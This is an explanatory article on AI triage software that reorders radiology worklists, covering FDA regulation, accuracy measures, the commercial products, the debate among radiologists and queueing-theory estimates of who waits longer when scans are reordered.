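# AI worklist prioritization in radiology and clinical triage queues

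## How AI changes the order in which scans are read

AI worklist prioritization uses image-analysis software to influence which scan a radiologist reads next. Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images, and write a report on each one for the doctor who ordered it. When scans come in faster than radiologists can read them, they wait in an on-screen queue called the worklist. AI triage software analyzes a scan before anyone opens it. If the software detects signs of an urgent problem, such as bleeding inside the skull or a clot in the arteries of the lung, it sends an alert or moves the scan up the list.

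The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the first product of this kind in 2018. By November 2026, one company, a2z Radiology AI, had clearance to flag 26 findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, as Imaging Technology News reported in *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026).

The argument for using AI to reorder scans is that delay does damage in some conditions and very little in most others. *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory*, by the FDA researchers Samuelson, Chen and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a stroke from a blocked large vessel in the brain, where a specialist who is alerted early can remove the clot and reduce the risk of death and disability. But triage software adds no radiologists, so when it moves one scan forward, the scans it passes wait longer.

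### Worklists and labels before AI

The simplest way to run a worklist is first-in, first-out (FIFO), where radiologists read scans in the order they arrive. Morgan, Branstetter and colleagues (2005) wrote in *The Prioritized Worklist* that the default list at their large university hospital was filtered by division, so that brain specialists saw brain scans, and then sorted by the time of the study. In January 2026, the Israeli company Aidoc described FIFO as the typical arrangement for emergency department scans, though Aidoc sells triage software and so has a reason to emphasize this.

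Most hospitals prioritize scans by label as well as arrival time. The doctor who orders the scan marks it "stat" (immediate), "urgent" or "routine", and radiologists read the stat scans first. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) reports that radiologists at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, typically read stat scans within an hour. In the paper's early 2017 data, the median wait for an interpretation of a routine head CT was 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours.

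Automatic sorting is also older than AI. Morgan's group wrote software that used fixed rules to move certain scans to the top of the list, regardless of what the images showed. It prioritized scans from the emergency room and scans that already had a preliminary reading from a trainee or another clinician. The average time to the final reading of those scans fell from 9.6 to 7.8 hours. The study compared one month with the next in one division, so other changes at the hospital could account for some of the drop.

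Priority labels also don't take the scan's findings into account, because a doctor chooses them from the patient's symptoms before the scan exists. Cellina, Cè and colleagues (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* that the emergency physician's priority usually sets the reading order but does not always match the abnormalities found.

Priority labels can fail because too many orders carry them. *4192 Decreasing Inappropriate STAT Image Ordering* (Cui, Chung and colleagues, 2020) counted 3,345 orders for CT of the chest, abdomen or pelvis over three months at the University of Chicago, and 51% of them were stat. The team called stat "the new routine" and expected to find a lot of misuse, but clinicians who reviewed the first 227 stat orders judged only 6% inappropriate. That preliminary figure undercuts the usual complaint about careless ordering. It suggests that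 a stat label can be justified for each patient and still be useless for sorting a queue, because half the queue has it.

The opposite failure is a dangerous finding in a scan labeled routine. It is rarer, and it is the failure that triage software is best suited to catch.

### One head CT, from scanner to report

Arbabshirani and colleagues tested their own software at Geisinger from January to March 2017, on head CTs that doctors had ordered as routine. One patient was an 88-year-old woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, whose mental state had changed over the previous week. Her doctor first suspected a sedative she was taking. When stopping it did not help, the doctor ordered a routine outpatient head CT. A scan like hers goes through these steps:

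1. The scanner finishes, and the images reach the hospital's picture archive (PACS, for picture archiving and communication system). The scan is now ready to read. **Wait time begins.**
2. The triage software receives a copy. Geisinger's neural network shrank each scan to a standard block of 24 slices and returned one answer for the whole scan, hemorrhage or no hemorrhage, in an average of 2.3 seconds. Commercial tools are also quick: RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a regulatory handbook, lists 13 seconds to notification for one chest X-ray product and 30 for another.
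3. The answer goes to the program that manages the worklist. At Geisinger a positive answer changed the label from routine to stat, which raised the scan's place in the list. A negative answer changed nothing.
4. A radiologist opens the scan. **Wait time ends and read time begins.**
5. The radiologist goes through the images and finishes the report. **Read time ends.** Wait time and read time together make up the report turnaround time.

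The radiologist reported bleeding in the woman's left temporal lobe within 39 minutes. The hospital admitted her and reversed the blood thinner, and a repeat scan 36 hours later showed that the bleed had not grown. Arbabshirani's group chose this case as an illustration, and cases like it were uncommon. The software upgraded 94 of 347 routine scans, and five of those showed new hemorrhages in outpatients.

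Step 3 looks simple only because Geisinger had just two levels to choose from. Schroeder, O'Donnell and Sippel describe the general problem in *Reporting Worklist Prioritization*, a proposal for a technical standard. If N scans are waiting when a new one arrives, the worklist manager can put it in any of N+1 places. An AI tool that detects strokes can't choose the place because it has no information about the other scans, so it can only supply one input. The worklist manager also needs the doctor's label, the turnaround time the hospital has promised, the patient's location and expected departure time, which radiologists are on duty, and perhaps the output of several other AI tools. Somebody must also settle difficult trade-offs in advance, such as whether a doubtful sign of something lethal goes before a clear sign of something moderately serious. Schroeder and colleagues wanted to ask chief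 radiologists that question, and expected the answers to differ between, for example, a children's service and a cancer practice.

### How a flag reaches the radiologist

A scan in which the software suspects its target finding is a flagged case. The flag can reach the radiologist in three ways.

The first is a pop-up on a side screen, which Aidoc uses in its tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, the pop-up shows a small, low-quality grayscale preview with a caption that marks it as for prioritization only. The preview has no arrow or circle on it, and the radiologist has to open the real scan in the archive.

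A flag can also appear in the worklist as a marker beside the patient's entry, such as an icon or a colored word. The order of the worklist stays the same, and the radiologist decides whether to read the marked scan early.

The flag can also change the scan's place in the list, as at Geisinger. This is active reprioritization, while pop-ups and markers are passive notification. Under passive notification, a radiologist must notice the flag and break from the existing order, whereas under active reprioritization, a radiologist who takes the next scan is already following the software's order. Whether radiologists actually behave differently under the two has to be tested by experiment.

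Hospitals can combine the modes. Morgan's rule-based tool of 2005, for example, both moved urgent scans and marked them. The terms used in the field also do not clearly distinguish the modes. The FDA's (2026) clearance summary for an Aidoc product lists it as "notification-only" but also says it provides "worklist prioritization". Readers of a study or a sales brochure therefore have to check what the tool actually did on the screen.

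### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Four terms describe how good the flags are. Suppose software checks 1,000 patients' head CTs for hemorrhage, and 50 of the patients have one. The numbers are invented, but the software's accuracy is close to that of several cleared products.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhage | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No hemorrhage | 95 | 855 | 950 |
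| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all scans that have the finding, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the finding that the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of scans without the finding that the software does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. The five hemorrhages in the unflagged column are false negatives. If flagged scans move to the front, those five patients wait behind the 140 flagged patients, 95 of whom have no hemorrhage.

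Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, or about one in three. This share (the positive predictive value) depends heavily on prevalence:

correct flags ÷ all flags = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a prevalence of 1%, the same software would produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a radiologist would be right to doubt any given flag.

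Manufacturers' figures usually come from test sets with far more disease than a real queue, which raises the share of flags that are correct. The test for the first cleared product used 300 scans, about half of them positive, and found a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. Roughly nine in ten flags were correct in that test. With the same sensitivity and specificity, roughly three in ten would be correct in a queue where 5% of scans are positive.

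Sensitivity was lower in live use at Geisinger, at 70%, with a specificity of 87%. Radiologists reported a hemorrhage in 60 of the 94 upgraded scans, so a sensitivity of 70% implies that about 26 other scans with hemorrhage stayed at routine priority. The count of 34 false positives may be slightly too high, because a neuroradiologist who reread those scans without knowing the purpose of the study thought that four of them probably did show blood, which the first reader had missed.

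### What US rules let the software do

The regulatory category for this software is computer-aided triage and notification (CADt), defined at 21 CFR 892.2080. It began on February 13, 2018, when the FDA permitted Viz.ai to market ContaCT, which analyzes CT images of the brain's blood vessels for a large blockage and sends a text notification to a stroke specialist. ContaCT went through the De Novo pathway, according to the FDA's announcement. This pathway is for new devices of low to moderate risk that have no predecessor on the market. The decision allowed later products to join the category by a shorter route, the 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

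ContaCT alerts another doctor in parallel and leaves the radiologist's worklist unchanged, although its category later came to include tools that reorder worklists. The evidence for it was the 300-scan accuracy test and a timing comparison in 44 correctly flagged patients. On average, the notification went out 7 minutes after the scan, compared with 59 minutes under usual care.

The regulation, which FindLaw carries in full, mostly limits what the software may do. The software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is available, but it does not mark or highlight any part of the original image or remove cases from a reading queue. It runs alongside the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases." According to the FDA's *Product Classification* entry, the software gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification, so it may not offer a diagnosis.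 Manufacturers must test whether the device provides effective triage, for instance by shortening the time to review, and the labeling must describe situations in which it may fail.

The rule forbids the device from removing anything from the queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not. The FDA's decision summary for ContaCT, available as Innolitics' *DEN170073*, explicitly states that trained radiologists read all images, however the software performs.

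The same summary explains why the FDA was relaxed about errors. A false positive takes a little of a specialist's time, and after a false negative no message goes out and the ordinary workflow picks up the case "without interruption". This reasoning is sound for a product that only sends messages, since a missed patient is no worse off than before, but it applies less well to a reordered list. Moving some scans up pushes others back, even though the FDA's 2026 documents for Aidoc state that the software does not deprioritize cases, and it never moves a scan down directly. As Schroeder and colleagues put it, "All priorities are relative." Samuelson's team at the FDA therefore set out to measure both the time saved for patients the software detects and the delay for those it misses.

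The FDA has since resisted loosening the rules for this category. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned for a partial exemption from 510(k) review for triage software and three related device types. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2025), a manufacturer with one clearance for triage software could have launched further triage products without a new review, provided it monitored them after launch. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and most of the roughly 45 commenters opposed the idea, and the FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA had looked back at several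 years of cleared applications under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis and found that it had put every one of them on hold at some stage, in each case partly over performance testing or results. Many of those applications came from companies with earlier clearances.

### What hospitals can buy now

For several years each product looked for one condition. The FDA (2020) cleared CuraRad-ICH for brain hemorrhage, for example. Aidoc has separate clearances for pulmonary embolism in scans that doctors ordered to look for it and, according to the FDA indications, for "incidental" emboli in scans taken for some other reason. As at Geisinger, the doctors who ordered this second group of scans didn't suspect a clot, so they didn't label the scans stat.

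In 2026 triage products expanded to cover many more findings. On January 7 the FDA cleared an Aidoc product that checks one body CT for 11 findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, injuries to the liver, spleen and kidney, and pelvic fracture. Aidoc sells it in a package with three earlier clearances, for 14 findings in all. Aidoc then received a second multi-finding clearance, which the FDA lists as covering collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm and shoulder fracture or dislocation. In September a2z added ten findings to its existing seven, including appendicitis and internal bleeding, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026). It reached 26 in November. Harrison.ai, with its petition still pending, obtained an ordinary FDA clearance for its Annalise triage software in March.

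Checking each scan for more findings creates more chances for a false alarm. Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% across its 11 new findings, well above the older figures, and about a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-finding tools. But the product flags a scan if it suspects any of the 11. If each check wrongly flags 2% of scans and the errors are independent, about 20% of scans with none of the findings would get at least one false flag (1 − 0.98¹¹). The true figure will be lower if the errors tend to fall on the same scans, so per-finding specificity alone doesn't determine how much of the worklist is flagged.

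From October 1, 2026, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays extra for eligible hospital inpatients whose scans go through Aidoc's multi-finding product. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported this from Aidoc's announcement.

How much of this is in daily use is harder to determine. Aidoc says its platform has analyzed more than 100 million patient cases. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a national survey, found that 81% of responding US departments used AI, mainly for stroke. The respondents saw little effect on their workload and had concerns about accuracy and false positives. Harrison.ai argued in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that AI assists with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The company was arguing for lighter regulation,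 which gave it an incentive to cite a low number. Still, the two figures are compatible, because a department counts as a user if it runs a single tool on its stroke scans, and most of what radiologists read is not stroke scans.

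## Four views on machine-ordered reading lists

In February 2025, the *American Journal of Roentgenology* published two opposing opinion pieces on AI triage in emergency radiology. Sowmya Mahalingam and Melissa Davis of the Yale School of Medicine argued for it, and Manoj Tanwar and Sandeep Bodduluri of the University of Alabama at Birmingham argued against it, according to *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* in Radiology Business.

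Some people think reordering the reading list saves time that matters to patients. Others think it seldom addresses the real cause of delay, or that it shifts risk onto patients whose scans rank low. Still others consider it a modest change, because a specialist reads every scan anyway. These views overlap considerably, and Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has made arguments for all of them.

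### Reordering saves time that matters

According to Jha's analysis, which HealthExec summarized, radiologists generally don't know how important a study is until they see the images. Until then they rely on the ordering doctor's label, which can be wrong. Jha considers this the specific problem that triage software addresses. Kiran Batra of UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas and colleagues described the consequence in a paper that Diagnostic Imaging covered. A scan ordered as routine typically goes to the bottom of the worklist, on the implicit assumption that it is less likely to show anything than a stat or urgent scan. That is probably true on average, but a patient whose routine scan does show something waits the longest. At Geisinger, the median wait for interpretation of a routine head CT was more than eight hours, while the software could check the scan in a few seconds.

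In *With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* (Yap, 2026), Robert Chen, the head of neuroradiology at Singapore General Hospital, says that faster reporting can make the difference between life and death, or between full recovery and lasting disability. The hospital's tool, iScreen, texts both the neuroradiologist and the treating doctor when it suspects a brain hemorrhage. Chen's colleague Sarat Kumar Sanamandra expects the message to prompt the neuroradiologist to look at that patient's scan before the rest of the queue. The hospital performs about 50 head CTs a day, and about one in ten shows bleeding, or roughly five a day.

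Jha adds that the software should look for the most reversible conditions, which may not be the most severe, and put them at the top of the list. Widespread bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled chambers has a dismal outlook from the start. A stroke from a blocked vessel may show only faint changes on the CT, but a clot-dissolving drug can reverse it if given promptly. Jha would therefore consider the stroke more time-sensitive.

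The argument is most persuasive when there are too few radiologists for the number of scans. Christoph Wald, chair of radiology at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, told the American College of Radiology's magazine, ACR Bulletin, that triage algorithms had performed well at night, when the emergency department is busy and very few radiologists are in the building (*Technology's Helping Hand*, 2022). Raza Mushtaq, a radiologist, says in Diagnostic Imaging's *How AI-Enabled Triage Helps Navigate Weekend Call Duties in Radiology* (2026) that a weekend shift may begin with 60 to 70 cases already waiting. Daniel Raskin of Sheba Medical Center in Tel Aviv extends the point to the whole specialty, arguing that the number of scans keeps growing, the number of radiologists hardly changes, and most radiologists still read first-in, first-out (Ridley, *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives*,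 2021). Sheba has been a test site for Aidoc's software since 2016, so Raskin's hospital had a stake in the question.

Mahalingam and Davis see prioritization software as a partial replacement for informal warnings from technologists, who operate the scanners. Technologists used to tell the radiologist when they saw something urgent or when a patient was visibly getting worse, and some still do. But workloads have grown, technologists have less time, and the radiologist may be reading from another site, so Mahalingam and Davis think departments can no longer rely on those warnings.

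Makers of prioritization software describe the benefit similarly. In a 2024 FDA filing for its lung embolism tool, Aidoc wrote that a suspected case gets attention earlier than it would under standard care alone.

Supporters such as Mahalingam and Davis acknowledge that radiologists complain about false alarms, and that these can cause inefficiency and "potential alert fatigue", meaning that people stop responding to alerts because so many are wrong. They still consider a small number of false positives acceptable in exchange for faster reports and a faster-moving emergency department. Their hospital has adapted its hemorrhage tool by tagging follow-up scans of patients with a known bleed, since a flag on such a scan may be accurate but give the radiologist no new information.

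### Reordering seldom touches the real bottleneck

Tanwar and Bodduluri doubt that radiologists have much of a queue to reorder. They say that practices already provide cover around the clock, with their own staff or with contractors, and that long worklists are "becoming less and less common". If a radiologist opens every emergency scan within minutes, moving one to the front saves almost no time. They also say the software has not sped up hemorrhage detection on CT, and they ask who will pay for it when payments to radiologists have been falling for a decade. The payment question has become somewhat less pressing since Medicare began paying extra for one multi-finding product in October 2026. Hospital data can test the claim about speed.

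In another version of this view, the main delay comes after the report. A patient with a suspicious chest X-ray needs a further scan, an appointment and often a biopsy before anyone can diagnose lung cancer. After LungIMPACT, a randomized trial in England, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that AI for chest X-rays from primary care should not include worklist prioritization. The trial tested prioritization alone, without changing the usual care pathway, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. Lung cancer is a hard case for the time-saving argument, though, because an hour matters far less than in a stroke.

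Some radiologists also say the software creates extra work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging and is a past president of the RSNA, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage algorithms can in some ways slow radiology down, because radiologists have to track down all the detections and work out which are true. This probably applies more to detection tools that mark many spots on an image than to triage tools that put a single flag on a scan the radiologist was going to read anyway. Even so, a radiologist who finds nothing on a flagged scan may well look again.

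Langlotz sees more promise in software that drafts the report. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, which sells such software, says that reporting used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. The figure may be high, since Chang has a product to promote. But if it is roughly right, most of a radiologist's time goes into work that reordering doesn't reduce. Reordering shortens the wait for particular scans but doesn't make any scan faster to read, so the queue as a whole gets no shorter.

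Jha partly agrees. He calls the value of triage "incremental" in countries like the United States, where radiologists are readily available, but expects far more from it where specialists are scarce. His example is a place with a CT scanner but no radiologist, where the nearest trauma surgeon is several hours away on undeveloped roads. If the software picked out the life-threatening scans, only those patients would make the journey, and the few regional hospitals would not fill up with people who need no treatment. Using the software to decide who travels goes well beyond reordering a worklist.

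### Reordering moves risk onto the cases ranked low

The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), which wrote the category into the agency's regulations, lists the software's risks to health. One is that the software fails to prioritize a scan with a positive finding, which can delay or misdirect the patient's care. Another is that positive notifications "may result in deprioritization of review of images from other patients."

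Aidoc's assurance that its software deprioritizes no cases is consistent with this, because Aidoc was describing what the software does to its own list, not what the FDA said may happen once a radiologist responds. A radiologist who answers a pop-up isn't reading other cases during those minutes, so a tool that only sends notifications can also delay them.

The FDA addresses both risks by requiring manufacturers to test and label their devices. But its example of a suitable measure is the time until prioritized images are reviewed, and a manufacturer that reported only this would omit how long the other scans waited.

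Patients with false negatives have the most to lose, since their scans also wait behind flagged ones that arrive later, including false alarms. Jha warns that false negatives and false positives can both put less urgent studies ahead of ones that need reading as soon as possible. His point about reversibility makes the problem look worse, because minutes matter most for strokes with faint signs, which are plausibly the ones software is most likely to miss.

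Tanwar and Bodduluri raise the question of who is to blame if the software fails to flag a critical case or wrongly promotes a trivial one. Dividing responsibility among the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor becomes complicated. Part of the difficulty is that when a sorted queue delays a patient, a lawyer can ask who judged that patient less urgent, whereas a first-in, first-out queue delays people without any such judgment.

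Few of the people who raise this risk treat it as decisive. Jha treats it as a caveat, and the FDA treats it as something manufacturers can control. Defenders of reordering also make the good point that a stat label displaces other patients in exactly the same way, and hospitals accepted that long ago. The disagreement is over how many minutes patients gain when the software detects their findings, how many they lose when it misses them, and whether anyone is checking those numbers.

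### Order is a modest intervention

Software that sorts a list seems modest compared with software that makes a diagnosis. "The algorithm does not do radiologists' work," Jha wrote. Radiologists keep the same responsibilities and do as much looking and thinking as before. Wald says radiologists at Lahey always decide whether an AI finding goes into the report, and he warns colleagues not to use triage tools to automate diagnosis. Sanamandra describes the Singapore tool as support for radiologists, not a replacement. Under Aidoc's filing, notified clinicians are responsible for viewing the full images.

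The argument for this view is that radiologists correct wrong rankings as they read, because the software can delay a reading but can't prevent one. They dismiss a false alarm when they open the scan, and they find a hemorrhage the software missed when its scan comes up in the queue. They can also ignore the list when they have information the software lacks, such as a phone call from a worried surgeon.

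All of this assumes that the list affects only when a radiologist reads a scan, not what the radiologist sees in it. Jha himself doubts that. He wrote that radiologists don't know whether a scan is positive before they look, but they will know how the AI classified it from its place in the queue. He suggests that a radiologist who would otherwise have called a scan normal may see an abnormality that isn't there, or hedge in the report. The opposite error seems just as possible. Yap describes how suspected hemorrhages at Singapore General Hospital are labeled "ICH positive" (for intracranial hemorrhage) while other scans show no reading, and a tired radiologist could easily take the blank for an all-clear.

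People tend to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and may overlook what the machine missed. Psychologists call this automation bias. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations under three conditions. The team found that AI outputs are "not cognitively neutral" and that radiologists often followed wrong ones, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The experiment supports the worry about worklists only indirectly, because advice on a particular mammogram is a stronger signal than a place in a queue.

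In practice, sorting scans is also hard to separate from advising on them. Wald says that triage algorithms work by carrying out a narrow diagnostic task, and that they give the radiologist a "look over the shoulder." Sometimes the software catches a small embolus that the radiologist missed. He rightly counts this as a benefit, but the software's flags can presumably also add false findings to a report. At Yale, radiologists can consult a heat map that shows the location of suspected bleeding, and at Sheba the software highlighted the suspected abnormality on the image. The FDA's list of risks also includes the inappropriate use of triage output for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis.

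The behavioral reply also applies to the freedom to override. Radiologists may read any scan next, but only skipping the top one requires a decision. If most simply take the top scan, whoever sets the order has more influence than the rules imply. Wald, Jha and Sanamandra all hold that reordering helps and leaves the radiologist in charge. Both claims can be true only if radiologists follow the list closely enough to save time and still read each scan as if they had never seen the list.

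### The factual questions

Much of the dispute turns on the length of the queue. Where radiologists open every scan within minutes, reordering can't save much time, and it can't cost the unflagged patients much either. A critic therefore can't argue, about the same hospital at the same hour, both that there is no queue to reorder and that reordering it is dangerous. Other parts of the dispute depend on how hospitals treat patients after the report, and on how people behave in front of a list. The views part on these questions:

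1. **How much time should flagged patients gain, and unflagged patients lose?** Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives predictions for different workloads and staffing levels.
2. **Do radiologists in working hospitals report hemorrhages and emboli sooner?** Tanwar and Bodduluri say they don't for hemorrhage, and Batra's group found that they did for embolism. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, examined how workflow conditions alter the time saved.
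3. **Does a faster report change what happens to the patient?** Raskin's team reported fewer deaths after Sheba adopted the software, whereas LungIMPACT found no faster route to a cancer diagnosis.
4. **How long do the cases ranked low actually wait?** The false negatives matter most here, along with any safeguard that limits their delay.
5. **Do radiologists read in the order they are given?** If they often depart from it, both the promised savings and the feared delays shrink.
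6. **Does AI triage work the same way in emergency departments and pathology?** In an emergency department the queue consists of patients, and in pathology it consists of tissue samples.
7. **How far does order alone change what clinicians choose from a menu or list?** A large order effect, meaning a change in people's choices caused only by the sequence of the items, would make it harder to call sorting a modest intervention.
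8. **Does expertise protect clinicians when the machine's ranking is wrong?** The case for leaving errors to the radiologist depends on it.

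## What queueing theory predicts for flagged and unflagged patients

Queueing theory predicts how much less time flagged patients wait and how much longer the others wait. Both amounts depend mostly on how busy the radiologists are.

### The FDA researchers' model

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, model scans as customers in a queue and radiologists as the servers. Scans arrive at random with a constant average rate, and the time of one arrival doesn't help predict the next (a Poisson process). Read times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reads and a few very long ones.

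Without the software, radiologists read scans in order of arrival. With it, the worklist has two priority classes, and radiologists read all the flagged scans before the unflagged ones, keeping to order of arrival within each class. The full model adds a higher class for scans that an emergency doctor asks a radiologist to read at once. These requests barely changed the time the software saved, probably because they delay other patients about equally with or without it.

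The model also assumes that radiologists always take the top scan and that a flag doesn't change how long they spend on it.

In the 2024 model, when a flagged scan arrives, the radiologist puts aside any unflagged scan they are reading, reads the flagged one and then picks up where they left off. Thompson's group acknowledges that some radiologists would rather finish the scan in front of them. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) chose interruption because many triage devices are designed on the assumption that radiologists read flagged cases immediately. That assumption also produces the largest possible saving in waiting time. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, added the option of finishing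 the current scan first. That version is easier to derive and is probably closer to what radiologists do when a read takes five minutes.

### One radiologist, no interruptions

Three quantities are enough for the simplest case:

- **u** is the share of time the radiologist is busy (queueing theorists call it traffic intensity).
- **s** is the mean read time.
- **p** is the share of scans that the software flags.

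Let W be the mean wait under FIFO. A new scan finds the radiologist busy with probability u. If read times are exponential, the scan in progress needs another s minutes on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it. The new scan therefore waits an average of u × s minutes for that read to finish.

It also waits for the scans ahead of it in the queue. Their average number is the arrival rate times W, a result known as Little's law. Each takes s minutes, and the arrival rate times s equals u, so together they take uW minutes. This gives W = us + uW, or:

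W = us ÷ (1 − u)

A flagged scan waits for the read in progress too, but otherwise only for other flagged scans, which make up a share p of arrivals. Its mean wait F satisfies F = us + puF, so:

F = us ÷ (1 − pu)

An unflagged scan has to wait for more. The read in progress and the flagged scans already in the queue take F minutes between them. If U is the unflagged scan's mean wait, the unflagged scans ahead of it take (1 − p)uU minutes, and flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it take another puU. Adding these up gives U = F + uU, so:

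U = F ÷ (1 − u) = us ÷ [(1 − pu)(1 − u)]

These results match the standard priority-queue formula that *Triage effectiveness* (Johansson, Fodor and colleagues, 2026) applies to emergency departments. An unflagged scan waits 1 ÷ (1 − u) times as long as a flagged one, where u is the fraction of time the radiologist is busy. It waits twice as long if the radiologist is busy half the time and 20 times as long at 95%.

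### Why the average wait stays the same

A share p of scans wait F minutes and the rest wait U, so the average over all patients is:

pF + (1 − p)U = F × [p(1 − u) + 1 − p] ÷ (1 − u) = F × (1 − pu) ÷ (1 − u) = us ÷ (1 − u)

This is the FIFO wait, so every minute that flagged patients gain comes from unflagged patients.

The result is exact only if flagged and unflagged scans take the same time to read. If flagged scans take longer, moving them forward makes more people wait behind the longer reads, and the overall average wait rises a little.

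Reordering can still be worthwhile, because it can move waiting from patients who have the disease to patients who don't. The software flags a share of diseased patients equal to its sensitivity, so their average wait is sensitivity × F + (1 − sensitivity) × U. Subtracting this from the overall average gives their mean saving:

saving = (sensitivity − p) × (U − F) = (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × (U − F)

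The false-positive rate is the share of disease-free scans that the software flags, or 1 − specificity. Since U is always larger than F, diseased patients wait less on average whenever sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate. Even software that flagged only 30% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones would meet this condition. Software that flagged scans at random, or flagged every scan, would not shorten diseased patients' average wait.

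Johansson and colleagues express the same threshold as sensitivity plus specificity above 100%. They also found it in simulations that used real arrival times from eight Swedish emergency departments. Patients there did not arrive in the steady random pattern that the formulas assume, so the threshold doesn't seem to depend much on that assumption.

The average wait for diseased patients includes the false negatives, who wait longer than they would under FIFO. If p is the fraction of scans flagged, and U and F are the mean waits in minutes for unflagged and flagged scans, a false negative waits an average of p × (U − F) minutes longer than under FIFO, and a correctly flagged patient waits (1 − p) × (U − F) minutes less. The added wait for a false negative is therefore small when the software flags few scans, and it equals the time a flagged patient saves when the software flags half of them.

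### A worked example

Suppose reads take 5 minutes on average, 15% of scans have the finding, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The software flags 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.22 of all scans. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, us is 4 minutes, and the waits are:

- FIFO: 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 minutes
- flagged: 4 ÷ (1 − 0.176) = 4.9 minutes
- unflagged: 4 ÷ (0.824 × 0.2) = 24.3 minutes
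- diseased patients on average: 0.9 × 4.9 + 0.1 × 24.3 = 6.8 minutes

The table repeats the calculation for a quieter and a busier radiologist. All times are mean minutes.

| Time busy | FIFO wait | Flagged wait | Unflagged wait | Diseased average | Saving for diseased patients | Loss for a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 4.9 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 4.3 |
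| 95% | 95.0 | 6.0 | 120.1 | 17.4 | 77.6 | 25.1 |

The same software saves diseased patients two minutes in one department and well over an hour in another. Tanwar and Bodduluri's claim that there is little queue to reorder fits the top row, while supporters who point to understaffed night shifts are describing something like the bottom row. As the saving grows, so does the extra wait for diseased patients the software fails to flag, from about 40 seconds to 25 minutes.

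At 80% utilization, 220 of every 1,000 scans are flagged and read about 15 minutes sooner each. The other 780 wait about 4 minutes longer each, so the total waiting time stays the same. But 85 of the 220 flagged patients don't have the disease, so nearly 40% of the time saved goes to false alarms. Only 15 of the 780 patients who wait longer have the disease.

The bottom row also supports the critics. If the department sent about one scan in six to another reader, the radiologist would be busy 80% of the time instead of 95%, and the average FIFO wait would fall from 95 minutes to 20. Diseased patients would wait only slightly longer than they do with the software at 95% (17.4 minutes), and everyone else would save more than an hour. But another reader costs money and may not be available.

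All these figures are averages, and some unflagged scans wait far longer than the average, which is why hospitals may want time limits.

### Interruptions and extra radiologists

Letting flagged scans interrupt a read in progress widens the gap between flagged and unflagged waits. In the 80% example, the flagged wait falls from 4.9 minutes to 1.1, the unflagged wait rises from 24.3 to 25.3 (counting the time a half-read scan sits aside), and the diseased patients' saving grows from 13.2 minutes to 16.5. With one radiologist and equal read times, interruption multiplies the saving by 1 ÷ u, so it matters less as the radiologist gets busier. In simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues, the saving was likewise about 1.25 times as large with interruption at 80% busy, and the advantage disappeared as the queue approached capacity. Interruption shortens a flagged scan's wait by at most one read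 time on average, here 5 minutes, which adds little when the saving is already well over an hour.

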